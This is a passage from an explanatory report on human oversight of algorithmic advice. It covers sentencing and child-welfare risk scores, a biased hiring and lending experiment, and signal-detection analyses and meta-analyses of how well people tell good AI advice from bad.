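| Risk information | 61.2 percent | 44.4 percent |

The information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by about as much. The average rate for the two men was about 53 percent with or without the information, so a study that measured only overall severity would have found no effect.

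The gap between the two men shifted by 30.5 points. With about 85 judges per description, the standard error is roughly 11 points, so the true shift could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 points. Skeem and colleagues also warn that the experiment may overstate the effect. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and judges in a real courtroom have much more information than a defendant's occupation and education.

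The result supports Green and Chen's claim that professionals can apply a score selectively, in this case by wealth. It provides little evidence about whether they can detect errors, because the researchers gave judges the same risk information about both men and did not plant a mistake in it.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether professionals would resist a discriminatory algorithm (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The applicants also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of the proceeds to give back.

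The researchers used these results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left both out. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one. All the professionals earned more if the applicants they picked did more sums or repaid more money.

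In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the AI's recommendations 55 percent of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. This is close to the 50 percent expected from random choice, so the professionals weren't following either AI blindly. The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Professionals without an AI favoured women, those with a fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with a generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

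The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but failure to detect the bias was probably not the problem. The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate and had shown them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

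The professionals could also lose money by rejecting the biased AI on principle. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time than they did with their own choices. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers said they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An overseer who knows about a bias may therefore still need permission and a reason to act on it.

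These professionals had little chance to use their experience because they saw only six facts about each applicant, the same six that the generic models used. The experiment kept the short profiles used in the lay experiments.

### Call workers who could check the record

The hotline workers mentioned earlier had much more information to work with. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risks that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

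A fault in the tool's database queries made some data about families appear as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores workers should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong that the researchers could compare how workers responded to right and wrong scores.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60 percent |
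| Displayed score of 11 to 15, other reports | About 30 percent |
| All reports displayed as needing approval to close | 66 percent |
| Those displayed that way by mistake | 57 percent |

Workers seemed to handle scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. When scores were too high, workers investigated clearly less often only if the displayed score was in the highest range. Their extra investigations of underestimated reports seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

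The workers had heard the call, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct history when the tool had counted it as zero. They could catch this kind of fault without predicting anything, as with the clerk's eleven arrests. The workers had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

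The study is not a randomised experiment, because a fault in the tool produced the wrong scores. The tool could overlook past contact with the agency only for families that had some. Families with underestimated scores therefore probably had more troubling records than other families with the same displayed score, and workers might have investigated them more often whatever score they saw. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the fault for calls from before August 2016, so they couldn't check how workers had treated similar families without a score.

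The figures also don't show that anyone noticed a mistake. A worker might always settle halfway between the displayed score and their own reading of the file. If two families both have a displayed score of 12, but the worker reads one file as an 18 and the other as a 12, the worker will settle on 15 for the first family and 12 for the second. The first family is then more likely to be investigated, even though the worker gave both displayed scores the same weight and didn't suspect that either was wrong.

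Evidence about how judges respond to faulty advice is also ambiguous. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. They may have noticed that the high recommendations were wrong, or they may just have preferred shorter sentences.

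The hotline study is the best evidence here that reviewers can compensate for faulty scores. Since the hiring and banking staff were also professionals, professional status alone can't explain why the hotline workers did better. Access to independent records is a likely reason, but the two studies also differed in the kind of error, the stakes and whether people had a reason to accept bad advice. An experiment could separate the effects of training and information by giving both professionals and laypeople either a short profile or a full file, with some scores altered at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to introduce such errors at random in live cases, so the experiment would have to use past cases. Professionals may be less careful with those because no child is at risk.

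### How reliable the online samples are

Online workers may also be poor stand-ins for laypeople in general. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, about 82 percent of participants had a college degree and about 60 percent were men. Participants rated their familiarity with machine learning at nearly 5 out of 7 on average, which is surprisingly high for the public.

Researchers try to keep out careless workers by setting an approval threshold, the minimum share of a worker's past tasks that clients must have accepted. Green and Chen set theirs at 75 percent, so people could take part even if a quarter of their past tasks had been rejected. Researchers also drop people who fail comprehension questions or attention checks. Noti and Chen used a simple attention question in their surveys, allowed each worker to take part only once, and analysed only those who finished all 50 cases. The share of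 people who remain after such checks varies widely between experiments.

| Experiment | People before exclusions | People analysed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen (2019), first bail experiment | 601 | 554 | 92 percent |
| Green and Chen (2021) | 2,685 | 2,140 | 80 percent |
| Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) | 862 | 493 | 57 percent |
| Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) | 1,438 | 531 | 37 percent |

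The counts in the first column aren't fully comparable, because some researchers counted everyone who started and others only those who finished. A high share of participants kept may be due as much to easy checks as to attentive workers.

Careless participants cast more doubt on some findings than on others. Suppose attentive people accept 70 percent of correct advice and 50 percent of incorrect advice, a difference of 20 points. If a quarter of the sample clicks at random, accepting half of each kind of advice, the difference falls to 15 points. Carelessness can therefore make people look worse at detecting errors than they are, but nearly everyone would have to be careless for the difference to disappear. Random clicking is also a poor explanation for racial gaps in how people use a score, because someone who doesn't read the profiles will treat black and white defendants alike.

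Language models create a different problem, because a participant who relies on one brings a second algorithm into an experiment meant to measure human judgment. An attention check that hides the right answer in a paragraph can't rule this out, since a language model can also read the profile and answer the check. Green and Chen's experiments, like most of the central ones, took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their results don't reflect chatbot use, though chatbots could affect newer online experiments. Participants have little reason to paste a profile into a chatbot when they can click on a risk estimate in ten seconds. They have more reason to do so when they must explain their reasoning in writing, and software could complete an entire survey.

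Recruiting professionals online doesn't avoid these problems. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited hiring and banking staff through business survey panels and selected them by the occupation and other details in their profiles.

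## What pooled data say about telling good advice from bad

Most of the experiments on risk scores are too small to show precisely how well people tell good advice from bad. Pooling many experiments gives a more precise average, although most of the pooled tasks do not involve crime or credit. Pooling also requires a measure that distinguishes people who notice that advice is wrong from people who are reluctant to take any advice.

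### Discrimination and readiness to accept advice

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses, provides such a measure. In the theory, an observer has some evidence that a signal is present and answers "yes" if the evidence exceeds a cutoff. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

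When the theory is applied to advice, the signal is that the advice is correct. Each recommendation seems more or less credible to the reader, who accepts it if it seems credible enough. Two numbers describe the result:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Here *H* and *F* are the shares of correct and incorrect advice, respectively, that the reader accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, and 16 percent about −1. The measure *d′* is discrimination, which is 0 when the reader can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice at all. The measure *c* reflects willingness to accept advice, and is positive for reluctant readers and negative for willing ones.

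Suppose a reader accepts 84 percent of correct advice and 50 percent of incorrect advice, so *d′* is 1 and *c* is −0.5. After a warning, the reader accepts 50 percent of correct advice and 16 percent of incorrect advice. The reader now rejects much more bad advice, but *d′* is still 1 and *c* has risen to 0.5. The cautions in the Loomis case could hardly do more than shift *c*, because they are the same in every file.

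Disclosing an AI's accuracy has the same limitation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, includes a simple model in which people follow an AI if its disclosed accuracy is higher than their own and ignore it if it is lower. Their choice doesn't depend on the particular case, so disclosure can change only how ready they are to follow the AI. To get better at telling good advice from bad, they need clues about the individual case, and according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training can all prevent overseers from noticing those clues.

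Measuring only accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people require before deciding. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people were about equally accurate with different designs of a decision aid, but they needed less evidence to confirm a suspect when the design gave a recommendation.

Researchers also have to leave out cases where people's first decision, made before they saw the advice, already matched it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants' first decisions matched 89 percent of the AI's correct predictions and 26 percent of its incorrect ones. Counting those matches as accepted advice would give a *d′* of about 1.9, even though participants had not yet seen any advice.

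### Ten datasets on how people resolve disagreements

For *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Their ten datasets cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, faked videos, news headlines and rearrest. They measured acceptance of the AI's advice only when the person and the AI initially disagreed.

The AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. It disagreed with people in about a third of cases, made up of 21 percent of all cases in which the AI was right and 13 percent in which it was wrong. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, which means they accepted 20 percent of the incorrect advice. These rates give

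*d′* = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

and a *c* of about 0.63. This is illustrative arithmetic from the pooled rates, and Berger and colleagues do not report it. A *d′* of 0.43 means that a randomly chosen piece of correct advice would seem more credible than a randomly chosen piece of incorrect advice about 62 percent of the time, where guessing would yield 50.

People rejected 80 percent of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 66 percent of the correct advice, so the 80 percent figure mostly reflects reluctance rather than vigilance. The next table keeps discrimination at 0.43 and varies only readiness. The last column gives the number of right answers in the 34 disagreements expected in 100 typical cases.

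| Readiness | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, as in the pooled data | 34 percent | 20 percent | 17.5 |
| Neutral | 58 percent | 42 percent | 19.9 |
| Willing | 80 percent | 66 percent | 21.2 |
| Always accepts | 100 percent | 100 percent | 21.0 |

Even the best cutoff would produce only about 21.5 right answers, half an answer more than following the AI every time. Someone this poor at telling good advice from bad would therefore gain almost nothing by overriding an AI that is usually right when they disagree.

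Berger and colleagues calculated *d′* and *c* separately for each dataset and concluded that people were too poor at telling good advice from bad and also took too little of it. The relative size of the two problems varied by dataset. In a task on deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so taking more advice would have been enough to help. In a task on book reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Their readiness to take advice was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have made a large difference. Explanations produced no clear overall pattern in either measure.

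The 0.43 figure probably understates how well a typical person tells good advice from bad, because it comes from averages over people with different cutoffs for accepting advice. Suppose two people each have a *d′* of 1, but one is sceptical (*c* = 1) and the other is trusting (*c* = −1). On average they accept 62 percent of correct advice and 38 percent of incorrect advice, which gives a *d′* of only about 0.62. In four of the datasets, different people made the decisions with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer acceptance from differences between groups.

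### Asking a second person instead of giving advice

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree," in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases without advice.

Their model shows how it differs from ordinary advice. If *h* is a person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's, and their mistakes are unrelated,

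accuracy with advice = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *H*

accuracy with a tie-breaker = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree. In those cases, a person given ordinary advice has to judge that advice well, while a tie-breaker only has to be good at the task itself.

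The procedure was more accurate than giving advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The gain in the beer review dataset was too small to matter. The procedure needs more staff because 22 to 49 percent of cases in the main results required a tie-breaker, though an appendix gives 20 percent for one dataset.

Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. Treating these as acceptance rates gives a discrimination score (*d′*) of about 0.48, nearly the same as for people who received advice, and a bias score (*c*) of about −0.31. By this calculation, most of the gain comes from siding with the AI more often, and very little from finding more of its errors.

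The pooled rates also imply that people would get roughly 69 of 100 cases right alone, 74 with advice and 77 with a tie-breaker. The AI alone gets 77. These approximate figures suggest that the tie-breaker recovers much of the accuracy people lose by rejecting advice, but doesn't improve much on the AI.

When the AI was wrong, the tie-break procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone. When the AI was right, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than giving advice. If those differences stayed the same, the procedure would be more accurate overall than giving advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time. An agency that keeps a reviewer mainly to prevent the AI's mistakes might still decide against it.

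The result could be different for a faulty score. In these datasets, the same cases were often difficult for both people and the AI, so a tie-breaker tended to repeat the AI's mistake. If a clerk enters eleven arrests instead of one into the algorithm, two people who read the correct file without seeing the score will not make that mistake. Berger and colleagues did not test errors of this kind.

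### The one dataset on rearrest

Only one of the ten datasets concerns rearrest. It comes from the participants in the 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton who answered before seeing the model's score. Berger and colleagues used 5,753 yes-or-no predictions by 271 people about 1,983 offenders. The model was right in 67 percent of these cases.

The tie-break procedure was 5.8 points more accurate than giving people the score, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 7.1 points, and it needed a second person in 38 percent of cases. The gain was 11.5 points for the third of participants who had been least accurate without advice, 3.2 for the middle third and 0.4 for the most accurate third. Luck probably exaggerates this contrast, because each person saw only 26 scored cases. Some of the least accurate were just unlucky, and a second opinion corrects errors due to luck as well as those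 due to poor judgment.

Participants in this experiment seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad than the pooled figure indicates. Judging by how their answers changed, they switched to the model's answer in about 18 percent of disagreements. Their accuracy rose by 0.9 points after they saw the scores. It would have risen by about 0.6 points if they had switched equally often whether the model was right or wrong, and chance could easily explain the difference. In the earlier study of yes-or-no advice by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, people similarly accepted about 23 percent of the advice, whether it was correct or not.

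### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is in units of standard deviations, so that tasks with different scales can be compared.

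People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A small part of this shortfall may arise because a group that does well by luck is more likely to become the benchmark.

Results varied widely around this average. The next table compares the combination with the better of the two alone, by type of experiment.

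| Kind of experiment | Difference from the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing an option or giving a number | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text | +0.19, not significant |
| Simple predictive model | −0.59 |
| Deep learning model | −0.02 |

The experiments on risk scores mostly fall into the categories that showed losses. People chose an option or gave a number, and the model was usually simple and usually predicted better than they did. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, but these often occur together, so the table doesn't show which of them caused the losses. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence had no significant effect, and neither did the type of participant.

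Whether the person or the AI is better alone may matter partly because it reflects how well people can tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time.

| Percent correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
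|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, these figures imply that people resolved about 86 percent of the disagreements about birds correctly. For hotel reviews, they resolved only about 60 percent correctly, while always siding with the AI would have been right 69 percent of the time. Laypeople predicting rearrest are much closer to the hotel review case.

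A group can be less accurate than the AI because it accepts the wrong advice or because it accepts too little advice. Overall accuracy can't separate the two, so the average loss of 0.23 does not directly measure how well people tell good advice from bad.

The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers checked only small samples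 of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis is only indirect evidence about risk scores.

### Where the experiments diverge

Differences in what people could check explain more of the divergent results than differences in how researchers presented the advice.

| Task | What people could check | How the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, yes-or-no advice | The same facts the program used | The outcome differed from the prediction | People accepted correct and incorrect advice about equally often |
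| Risk ratings with altered COMPAS scores | A short profile | Researchers moved every score up or down | Ratings followed the false scores, but no sound scores were mixed in |
| City photographs | Details in the picture | Researchers scripted the mistakes | People with a well-calibrated AI did better than the AI alone |
| Child-maltreatment calls | The call and the county's records | A fault turned some data into zeros | Workers investigated underestimated reports about twice as often as others with similar scores |

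In the first row, two defendants with identical profiles can have different outcomes, so even a perfectly attentive reader could not achieve a high *d′*. A photograph, by contrast, may contain a street sign that contradicts the AI. The pooled *d′* of 0.43 comes mostly from tasks like the photograph one, where some errors are visible in the material, so it is a poor estimate of how well people would do with either a short profile and a sound score or a full file and a faulty score.

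Feedback has mostly affected how readily people follow advice. For example, it made people follow a rearrest algorithm less, and it made people reject an overconfident AI's correct advice along with its incorrect advice. Learning how often a model fails does not help people recognize its failures unless those failures have something visible in common.

But having the information is not always enough. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see the odd layout, but people who also saw the model's formula corrected the price as well as the others did only when they were warned about the layout. Unlike the Loomis cautions, that warning was about a particular case and told people what to look at.
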